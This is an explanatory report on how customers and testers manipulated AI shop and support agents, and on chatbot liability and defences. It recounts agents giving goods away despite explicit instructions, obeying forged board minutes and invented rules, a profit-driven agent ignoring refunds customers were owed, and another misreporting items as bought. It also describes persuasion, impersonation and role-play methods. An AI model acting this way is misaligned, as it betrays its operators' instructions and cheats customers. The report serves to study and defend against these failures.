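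The customer has some good counterarguments. The owner had let the chatbot record orders, which made it seem more like a salesperson than an FAQ page would. It was the only representative available for fifteen hours a day. Some shops do offer 80% off, for instance in clearance sales, and customers are allowed to haggle. He also typed the code into the comments, where the owner was bound to see it, and someone who knew the offer was worthless might have been less open.

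Those comments also weaken his claim that a contract existed. English law usually treats an online order as the customer's offer, which the shop can accept or refuse. If so, the customer offered to buy the goods at 80% off, and the owner refused. The deposit complicates this, because under some shops' terms taking one could count as accepting the order. But the system that took the money had already rejected the discount, so the shop could still argue that the agreed price was the full price.

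Different facts could easily change the result. If a customer asks once whether there is a discount on large orders, and the chatbot offers 10% with a code that works at the checkout, the shop would struggle to show that anything looked wrong. If the customer haggles for a few minutes and gets 25%, the outcome is much harder to predict. A shop can avoid most of this uncertainty by having its ordinary software set the limits on price.

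A claim for negligent misrepresentation, like Moffatt's, would help the British customer little. It would compensate him for what he lost by believing the chatbot, and he already has his deposit back. Only a contract would entitle him to the value of the discount, about £6,400 if the goods were worth £8,000. Moffatt had already paid for the flights when the airline refused the refund, so a misrepresentation claim was enough.

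### English law after the 2026 statement

No reported English ruling settles whether a chatbot's promises to customers bind the business. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes views on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harm caused by AI, which courts don't have to follow. Under its analysis, a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it, or if it expressly or implicitly vouches for what the chatbot tells people.

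A business normally presents the chatbot on its website as speaking for the business. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a court would probably treat such a chatbot's statements as the business's own. But someone who merely passes on text labelled as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. This leaves some room for disclaimers, though small print under a chatbot called "customer service" would be a poor basis for claiming that the business was only passing on text.

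The Taskforce would also look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, rather than in the false statement itself. Rivers inferred negligence largely from the wrong answer and the airline's silence, so a well-prepared English defendant might do better than Air Canada. But the Taskforce's statement deals mainly with tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, while the British discount is mostly a question of contract.

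The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, is more direct. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and orders to compensate consumers. The guidance tells businesses to have someone regularly review the agent's conversations, and to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. With that disclosure, Giacomelli might have doubted Quinn's figure, knowing that no person had chosen it.

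Comparing the chatbot to an employee doesn't settle the discount case, because an employee's unauthorised 80% discount would raise the same questions about what the customer knew. Consumer law may also not apply, because it protects only consumers and it is unclear from the post whether the customer, who ordered more than £8,000 of goods, was buying for a business.

### Rulings and rules in other countries

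The most senior court to rule so far is the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which ruled on 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments. A consumer association had sued because Aesthetify's chatbot described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, and prohibited the claims. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the ruling was not final as of June, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

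DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend in which companies are in effect strictly liable (liable even without fault) for what the chatbots on their websites tell people. The Canadian decision itself does not go that far, because Moffatt had to prove negligence. The German case concerned misleading advertising, and an order to stop a false claim does not entitle any customer to a promised price. But both decisions reject the excuse that the chatbot is a third party.

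A Chinese ruling seems to point the other way. In June 2025, a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that the court held that an AI cannot act as an agent or representative and that the chatbot's promise did not express the company's intention. Neither side appealed.

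The case is very different from one in which a shop's chatbot quotes the shop's own prices, because the company had developed the chatbot as a general source of information and had never sold anything that the promise concerned. But the court's reasoning would also apply to a shop's chatbot, which is no more capable of intention than any other. If other courts adopted that reasoning, customers would have to rely on claims about careless or misleading statements. Liang adds that Chinese courts still expect companies to give users clear warnings.

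Regulators have mostly taken the customer's side. On 18 November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission published guidance on how existing law applies to AI. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that a business can be responsible under the Fair Trading Act if its chatbot promises a refund policy it does not offer. The maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000 for each breach. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that a robot can represent a company in most circumstances, and that blaming the chatbot will not excuse deceptive practices. The division did not investigate Brown's case, so her statement was not tested there.

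As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no American court decision like the Canadian or German one. In 2025 California enacted AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others. A Californian shop sued over an 80% discount could therefore not argue that its chatbot acted autonomously, but it could present evidence that the customer had spent an hour obtaining the discount.

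## An AI shopkeeper talked into giving away its stock

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic employees, and they soon talked the model into giving them discounts and free goods. The experiment is better documented than most disputes over a chatbot's promises, where outsiders see a few screenshots at best, because the people who ran it could read the chatbot's conversations and published many of its failures.

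### The shop and its tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published on 27 June 2025, describes the first phase of an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the system prompt, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

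Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge, and it answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and change prices at the checkout. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. It also had an email tool for ordering from wholesalers and asking for help with restocking, but the tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

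### Discounts and metal cubes

Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other customers then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

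Customers did not steer Claudius into all of these mistakes. Quoting a price below cost to someone who only asked for the price, for example, involves no persuasion. Claudius also made mistakes that lost the shop money without pleasing a customer. When someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

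Corrections did not last. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, given that staff made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In the same conversations, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so it followed the developer's safety rules far more consistently than it pursued the shop's goal of making money.

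Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar behaviour across seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents ran on six models and served more than 500 people, but none made a meaningful profit. Andon Labs calls all of them "very sycophantic" and reports that they gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, had started a promotion in which everything cost $1. A customer who didn't want anything in stock asked whether he could buy credit to use later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer then asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first calculated this as $1,000 of credit, but when he told it to redo the arithmetic, it raised the figure to $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit.

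Andon Labs counts this as a $49,000 loss, but it was only on paper, and the agent cancelled the promotion's orders after someone questioned its finances. The agent had made its ruinous offer before anyone pressed for one, so the second customer only had to insist that it honor the terms.

### Newer models, procedures and a CEO

A follow-up with the same main title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared in December 2025. It describes a second phase in which Anthropic replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. When a customer requested a new product, it now had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Prices rose and waits grew longer,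 but the quotes were more realistic.

Claudius also got a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, whose title was CEO. Cash set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% in number and the number of items given away fell by half. The business opened machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

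Although Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency, it still approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of those it decided. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The extra refunds could outweigh the savings from fewer discounts. Suppose a shop selling $10 items used to give 100 discounts of 20% and 10 full refunds a month, at a cost of $300. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, it would give up $340. Anthropic published the proportions without the starting numbers, so the real balance is unknown, and some of the refunds may have been owed.

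Anthropic thinks the required procedures were among the most effective changes and that the business may have become profitable in spite of its CEO, Cash. Both judgements are plausible, but the experiment can't separate the causes because the models, instructions, tools and procedures all changed over the same months. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which alone would have reduced discounts. To measure what Cash contributed, Anthropic would have had to run similar shops with and without it.

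Claudius remained easy to mislead. During a vote on the CEO's name, one employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had backed "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

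Ignorance of the law caused trouble too. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

### The newsroom trial

By then, few employees were still trying to break the system, so Anthropic lent it to The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine there, describes the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which the Greek news site To Vima republished. The trial began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator and a touchscreen. It had no locks or sensors, so payment depended on customers' honesty.

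The first version again used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people talked to it. Stern then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to persuade Claudius that the year was 1962 and that it was selling snacks in the basement of a Moscow university. After several hours and more than 140 messages, Claudius took on the role and declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All".

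Claudius planned for this to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them all away.

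These purchases and giveaways left the business more than $1,000 in debt. The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic switched to a second version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long came back with a PDF that appeared to show the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the decision and made everything free again.

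### Persuasion, false authority and forged evidence

People used quite different methods in these episodes. In another case from Andon Labs, some customers impersonated one of the company's employees. The software showed the agent only the names of Slack users, so the customers created a profile identical to the employee's and convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human had to complete every purchase.

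| Episode | Method | Result | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount codes in phase one | Persuasion | Cheap and free goods | Nothing, since the requests needed no lie |
| Credit promotion | Persuasion, using the agent's own offer | $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Nothing, since the customer quoted the offer correctly |
| Soviet vending machine | Persuasion through role-play | A free-for-all | The system prompt |
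| "Big Mihir" | Unsupported claim to speak for others | An employee announced as CEO | A count of the votes |
| Copied staff profile | False claim of authority | MacBooks offered at $5 | The account behind the name |
| Invented disclosure rule | False claim of authority | All prices set to zero | A question to the newspaper's managers |
| Board papers | Forged evidence | All prices set to zero again | A question to Andon Labs |

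The discount requests are the clearest cases of ordinary conversation, because customers of any shop might make them. Long's first attempt also relied on talk alone, though few real customers would spend hours on it. Barry's attempt is borderline because he directly ordered Claudius to stop charging, but Claudius had a reason to obey only if the rule was real. The forged minutes are closer to direct injection, since they contained explicit orders presented as coming from the shop's owners.

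These failures need different remedies. A check on identity or documents would have stopped the impostors and the forger, but it would not have prevented the discounts. Those customers may have been entirely truthful, and the shop needed a firm limit on what Claudius could give away.

### Why the shopkeeper gave in

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions the way "a friend who just wants to be nice" would. The discounts fit this explanation well, and so does the range of models Andon Labs tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b as well as Claude. If agents from different developers are all too eager to please, the cause is probably something their training has in common.

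But a model that simply agreed to customers' requests would have accepted $100 for the Irn-Bru, which would have suited both the customer and the shop. Poor commercial judgement must explain some of the losses. Nobody in the project compared the models with versions trained differently, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Stern another possible cause for the newsroom collapse. Claudius's context window may have filled up with instructions and conversation, which made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. The timing fits, since the first version held out against a few people and gave way after nearly 70 joined. Andon Labs also found that reminding its agents of their profit goal helped keep them on track, although a similar reminder made no difference to newer models in *TACT-Bench*.

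More people also meant more attempts. Suppose each person has an independent 3% chance of persuading the AI shopkeeper to give goods away. The chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with five people and 88% with 70, and a single success makes the goods free for everyone. This could produce the same collapse even if the model's memory were perfect. The effect of the forged papers is also hard to explain by a crowded context window, because the papers gave the agents a new and apparently official reason to stop charging. Showing the same papers to a freshly started copy would help settle the question.

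The third explanation concerns the supervisor, Cash, which Anthropic says shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. If each agent wrongly accepted 20% of forged documents and their errors were independent, only 4% of forgeries would get past both. If they always made the same errors, 20% would, and Cash would catch none of the forgeries Claudius missed. In the newsroom, Cash also heard about the board's decision from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to check.

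Having a model check another copy of itself can help. When Guo and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-5-Mini check every reply, human attackers succeeded in fewer tasks. But Cash's job was less specific than checking replies, and it spent a lot of time talking with Claudius. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until stricter instructions mostly stopped it.

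Andon Labs saw agents' language grow more extravagant as they wrote to each other. One CEO agent described a delay in processing refunds as a nuclear apocalypse. A supervisor built on a different model from the shopkeeper's might not share some of its errors, but if that model were just as sycophantic, it could still approve most requests. Anthropic did not report testing such a supervisor.

### Testers who wanted it to fail

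Both phases ran without special defences against manipulation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that the newsroom model also had fewer guardrails than the Claude models customers use. A business could therefore expect a current commercial model to resist manipulation better, though the project doesn't show how much better.

The testers were also unusual. Andon Labs reports that people usually tried to fool each of its agents several times a day, and acknowledges that this makes the tests less realistic. Employees and journalists could try anything without risking a lawsuit or a closed account, and the journalists had been invited to cause trouble. Neither company published a count of failed attempts, so an attack success rate can't be calculated. The episodes are strong evidence that these failures can happen, but only weak evidence of how often they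 would happen in an ordinary shop.

### Later agents and real customers

Andon Labs has since put newer models in charge of businesses open to the public. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026, run by an agent called Luna. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Customers have to ask it for prices through a telephone receiver. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a shop worker said that bargaining with Luna for money off is the most consistent thing customers do, though the article gives no figures on discounts.

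Luna's losses are poor evidence of manipulation. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a September report by the news site SFGATE that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that the reporter found no other customers in the shop. Sales fell far short of the cost of running the model. The rent is $7,500 a month, so if it comes out of the same account, five months of rent would explain most of the drop.

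The published mistakes at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm are also plain errors. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

In the closest thing to a repeat of the newsroom trial, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to make Vendo misbehave. Vendo was an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that it refused to buy firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a request from an editor who had forged a letter on a hotel's letterhead, with the names of senior staff, to make the request look official.

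This result is better than the one with the board papers, but the two tests may not be comparable. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, took the letter as an attempt to get illegal goods, which even the first Claudius refused to supply. A forged letter asking for free snacks would have been a closer comparison. Vendo did badly at the ordinary part of the job. When it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

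According to Lichtenberg, Petersson also told Fortune that Anthropic's original machine now runs so well that he doubts humans could do much better. He gave no figures, and he sells the technology. By late 2025 the machine's customers had mostly stopped trying to trick it, so a year with few problems might be due as much to their boredom as to a stronger model.

A newer model can also fail in the opposite direction. Andon Labs had several models run vending machines for a simulated year and told each to make more money than its rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, partly by ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. An operator who tells an overly generous chatbot to focus on profit could lead it to cheat customers.

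No public result shows how often real customers have talked a 2026 model into an unauthorised discount or free goods. Andon Labs is well placed to measure this, because every sale at Andon Market goes through a conversation with Luna. It would need to publish how many customers asked for a discount, how many got one, and how many of those discounts broke a rule Luna had been given.

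## A support assistant that sent password resets to strangers

The journalists who emptied Claudius's vending machine needed hours of argument and forged documents. But in spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI-assisted support tool to send password reset links to email addresses not linked to those accounts. Much of the press reported that the strangers had tricked a chatbot, while Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed a bug in other software.

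### What Meta told the states

Meta had been under pressure over its customer support for years. A *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleged that the company did nothing for users who lost their accounts to hackers, because it had laid off much of its support staff. The complaint cites a letter in which state attorneys general told Meta that reports of account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year.

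In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced a test of an AI support assistant. In March 2026 Meta released the assistant widely and said it could handle password resets, among other tasks, on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of their accounts, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

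Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes what went wrong. A person locked out of Instagram could ask a tool called High Touch Support to email them a reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the email address didn't match the one on the account, but it sent the link anyway. Whoever received it could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone.

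The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) repeats a report that people on Telegram had discussed the flaw since March, while Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, write that a group of hackers discovered it in May. Several groups may have found the flaw separately. Meta has access to the reset records, so its date of 17 April is probably the best guide to when the misuse began.

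### How many accounts

The Maine listing gives a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta's letter lists 37 in Nebraska. These are users without two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound because the real owners may have done some of the resets themselves, and SecurityWeek reports the same caution about the total.

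ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all 20,225 victims in the United States, but Maine's form records only the total number affected. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the American population but only 0.3% of the victims. This could be because many victims lived abroad, or because attackers looking for valuable usernames found few in those two states.

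Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents, report a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, and say attackers breached 20,000 of them. The attackers also took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. The two totals don't necessarily conflict, because two-factor authentication may have kept attackers out of the other 14,000 accounts after the system sent a reset link. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to explain that attackers had triggered resets on accounts with this protection without getting in. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reports that the people who publicised the flaw also said it failed against such accounts.

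An intruder could have read private messages and seen the owner's phone number and date of birth, but Meta doesn't know what anyone looked at. The attackers used the account of a senior Space Force official to post pro-Iranian messages. Sellers on Telegram advertised short usernames, which can be worth thousands of dollars.

Many reports also list the Obama White House's dormant Instagram account, which someone defaced at about the same time. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the break-in but disputed that the attackers had used this flaw. Neither side has published evidence that settles this.

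### A tricked chatbot or a broken check

Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) describes attackers talking the chatbot into handing over accounts, and quotes experts who called this prompt injection. One of them, Engin Kirda of Northeastern University, said scams that used to target people now target agents. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which first reported the filing in Maine, also describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot.

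Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path" that should have compared the addresses. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told The New York Times that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Meta's explanation accounts well for how easy the attack was. If a program fails to compare two addresses, a plain request works as well as a clever one, and the same request can work on thousands of accounts. The explanation also fits the fact that two-factor authentication still protected accounts, since that check happens at login, after the support tool has finished.

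In the press version, outsiders reached the flaw through a chat that accepted ordinary language, by falsely claiming to own the accounts. They lied about their identity, like the customer who claimed to manage a branch of the camping shop, but they didn't command the assistant to override anything. Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for letting a support bot carry out an account takeover in one step.

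However, the model could still have been tricked, even though the attack was easy. The commercial models in *TACT-Bench* failed every time in one account recovery scenario, so a model can fail as consistently as a faulty program. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the strangers' requests the tool refused. If the refusal rate varied with the wording, that would suggest the model's judgement had mattered.

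The sources have different weaknesses. Meta had an incentive to blame a routine bug, because it had just introduced an AI agent that other businesses could use for customer service. But it gave that explanation in a formal notice to state attorneys general, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, so the explanation deserves considerable weight. The early press reports relied largely on videos and screenshots from people who claimed to have used the flaw, which can't show the code behind the chat. Reuters' experts gave their opinions before Meta published its explanation.

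The phrase "functioned as intended" leaves unclear whether the model was supposed to check the address. Meta may have designed it to pass along any address and relied on other code to reject the wrong ones, in which case the model worked as designed. Or the model may have had instructions to compare the addresses itself, with the code as a second check, and both failed. Meta hasn't published the system prompt, the transcripts or the code, and it is unclear whether the model could see the registered address at all.

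Outsiders don't know whether the check had ever worked. Meta's use of the word "bug" suggests that somebody had written one. But Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters he thought the model had powerful tools "without privileged access controls", which suggests that the check never existed. The code's history would quickly settle the question.

### Persuasion and authorisation

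Two kinds of check protect an account. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that person may have what they are asking for. For a password reset by email, the authorisation rule can be very short. If E(a) is the set of email addresses registered to account a, the software may send a reset link to address e only when

$$e \in E(a)$$

A program can check this rule by comparing strings. The rule doesn't depend on the conversation, so an angry message, a sad story and an injected command all produce the same result as a polite request. An attacker can still talk the model into requesting a reset, but the link will go only to the account's owner, if it is sent at all. The tool had a confused deputy problem, which engineers know how to fix.

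If Meta's account is correct, the strangers did not need to persuade the chatbot, because a web form with fields for a username and an email address and the same faulty code behind it would have sent them the same links. The father who got 15% off a tent could not have got it from a form, because the discount came from the model's reply to his story. Preventing discounts like his requires changing how the model responds to such stories or no longer letting it decide who gets a discount.

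| Does the model refuse the stranger's request? | Does the code check the address? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No link |
| No | Yes | No link |
| Yes | No | No link this time |
| No | No | The stranger receives a link |

The third row shows why a model that refused more of these requests would be a poor substitute for the check. If a model refused 99 out of 100 and each attempt were independent, an attacker who asked 300 times would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one link.

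In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expected Meta to block this tactic but argued that there are many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots built on language models aren't trustworthy enough for this work. He is right about persuasion in general. But a working address check does block, as a class, all requests for a link to an unregistered address, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

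His objection is stronger for users who have lost their old mailbox. The short rule would lock them out for good, so they need some other way to prove the account is theirs. Meta lets some of them submit a selfie video. A person or a model then has to judge the evidence. If a model does this, or can waive the requirement, a stranger can again try to persuade it to hand over the account. Meta's notice doesn't discuss such cases.

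### A help desk that answers everyone at once

The Next Web gives human support agents too much credit when it writes that one would have verified the caller's identity. The same article says that thieves used to bribe telephone company employees to transfer victims' phone numbers. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs that attackers can manipulate human support staff into giving them access to other people's accounts, and that chatbots are just as eager to help.

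The larger difference is how many accounts one mistake can affect. In an invented example, a help desk worker spends ten minutes on each call and believes one impostor in fifty. To steal 20,000 accounts, impostors would have to make about a million calls, taking staff about 167,000 hours. Somebody would probably notice the unusual number of reset requests for famous people's accounts long before then.

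Meta advertised that its assistant could respond in under five seconds. It could also serve many people at once, all through the same faulty code. An impostor who fools one support worker may get a more careful one next time, but a software flaw remains until somebody repairs it. Once people began sharing the method, newcomers could use it without learning to deceive anyone.

Central software also has advantages. Meta could stop the resets for everyone on the day it discovered the problem, whereas a company with thousands of gullible employees would have to retrain them all. Meta's records let it estimate how many accounts strangers had entered. Software can also be set to detect a surge in resets to unfamiliar addresses, although whatever monitoring Meta had did not stop these resets for 44 days.

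404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that users whose accounts were stolen had no way to reach a person for help. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes, but her experience may not be typical. In March, Meta (2026) had promised that people would keep a key role in its "highest risk and most critical decisions", but its examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, not account recovery.

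Returning all of this work to people would have drawbacks too. Meta says its improvements in 2025, which included AI, raised the success rate of hacked-account recovery in the United States and Canada by more than 30%. This is a relative increase, so a 30% rise would take a rate of 50% to 65%. Meta did not publish the starting rate. The figure also predates the assistant's wide release in March 2026, so it doesn't measure how many honest owners this tool helped.

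### Repairs and what followed

On 31 May Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link that had come through the faulty code. It then blocked access to potentially affected accounts until their owners authenticated themselves, and told the owners to choose new passwords. According to Maine's listing, Meta notified users on 19 June and did not offer identity theft protection.

Stone announced on 1 June that Meta had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed that the flaw could still be exploited, according to The Next Web. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier without noticing, and sellers of stolen usernames had a reason to claim that their method still worked. Still, nobody has published enough to confirm that the attacks had stopped by then.

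Meta promised the states that it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool and would review similar recovery systems across its platforms. Internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw show that Meta paused only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and agreed to leave all its other products on. This is defensible if the bug affected only that route, but Meta made the decision while its wider review was still under way.

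As of early December 2026, Meta doesn't appear to have announced the tool's return, and no lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the incident appears to be public. The company also filed notices in California and Vermont, but a breach notice doesn't mean a state has opened an investigation. The class action over hacked accounts and poor support began in September 2024, long before the faulty tool sent any reset links.

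## Limiting what a misled chatbot can do

If Meta's software had compared two email addresses correctly, strangers could not have obtained a reset link, no matter how the support assistant handled the request. Many security engineers now build systems around such checks. They assume that some text will eventually mislead the model despite its training and detectors, so they restrict what a misled model can do.

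### A support worker who will sometimes be fooled

OpenAI argued for this approach in March 2026, using the example of an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The planted email read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, and in testing it worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI compares catching such an email with a filter to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

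OpenAI treats injection as a form of social engineering and compares an agent to a human customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Customers lie to such workers and occasionally threaten them. The employer gives the worker rules but expects that someone will sometimes get around them, so the refund software limits how much one worker can give away. OpenAI advises operators to ask what controls should apply to a human in the same job and to build those controls for the agent.

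Comparing a chatbot to a gullible worker is useful because it covers both the customer who pleads for a discount and the stranger who plants a command. It is a less reliable guide to how strict the controls should be. A limit of £50 per refund protects a shop reasonably well if the worker serves 40 customers a day. A chatbot could refund £50 to 4,000 customers overnight, costing the shop £200,000, so it also needs a limit on total refunds.

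OpenAI also looks for pairs of what security engineers call sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email the agent reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as opening a link. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism guards one kind of sink by stepping in when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

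### Powers, approvals and records

Least privilege starts with leaving out tools that the job doesn't need. For the tools that remain, David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If Aᵢ is the set of actions that party i may take, then a model that has read text from n parties may take only the actions in

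$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

Suppose the camping shop's chatbot can look up any order and print any return label. The customer with the torn tent is allowed to see only her own orders and return only her own goods. Once the model has read her message, the software should limit it to those actions, which it can do by tying both tools to her login. If the model then reads a stranger's review of a stove, the software should also stop it from printing her label for the rest of that conversation, because the reviewer has no rights over her order.

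The rule is safe but very restrictive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* traces the idea behind it to K. J. Biba's 1977 computer security model, in which a program that reads less trusted data can no longer authorise more trusted actions.

Requiring human approval lets an operator keep a risky tool in place. Its main weakness is fatigue, because people who have to approve every action soon stop checking what they approve. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that tired experts are vulnerable too. The security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing email a month earlier while jet-lagged. Even an alert reviewer can miss what the screen doesn't show, such as data hidden in non-printing characters.

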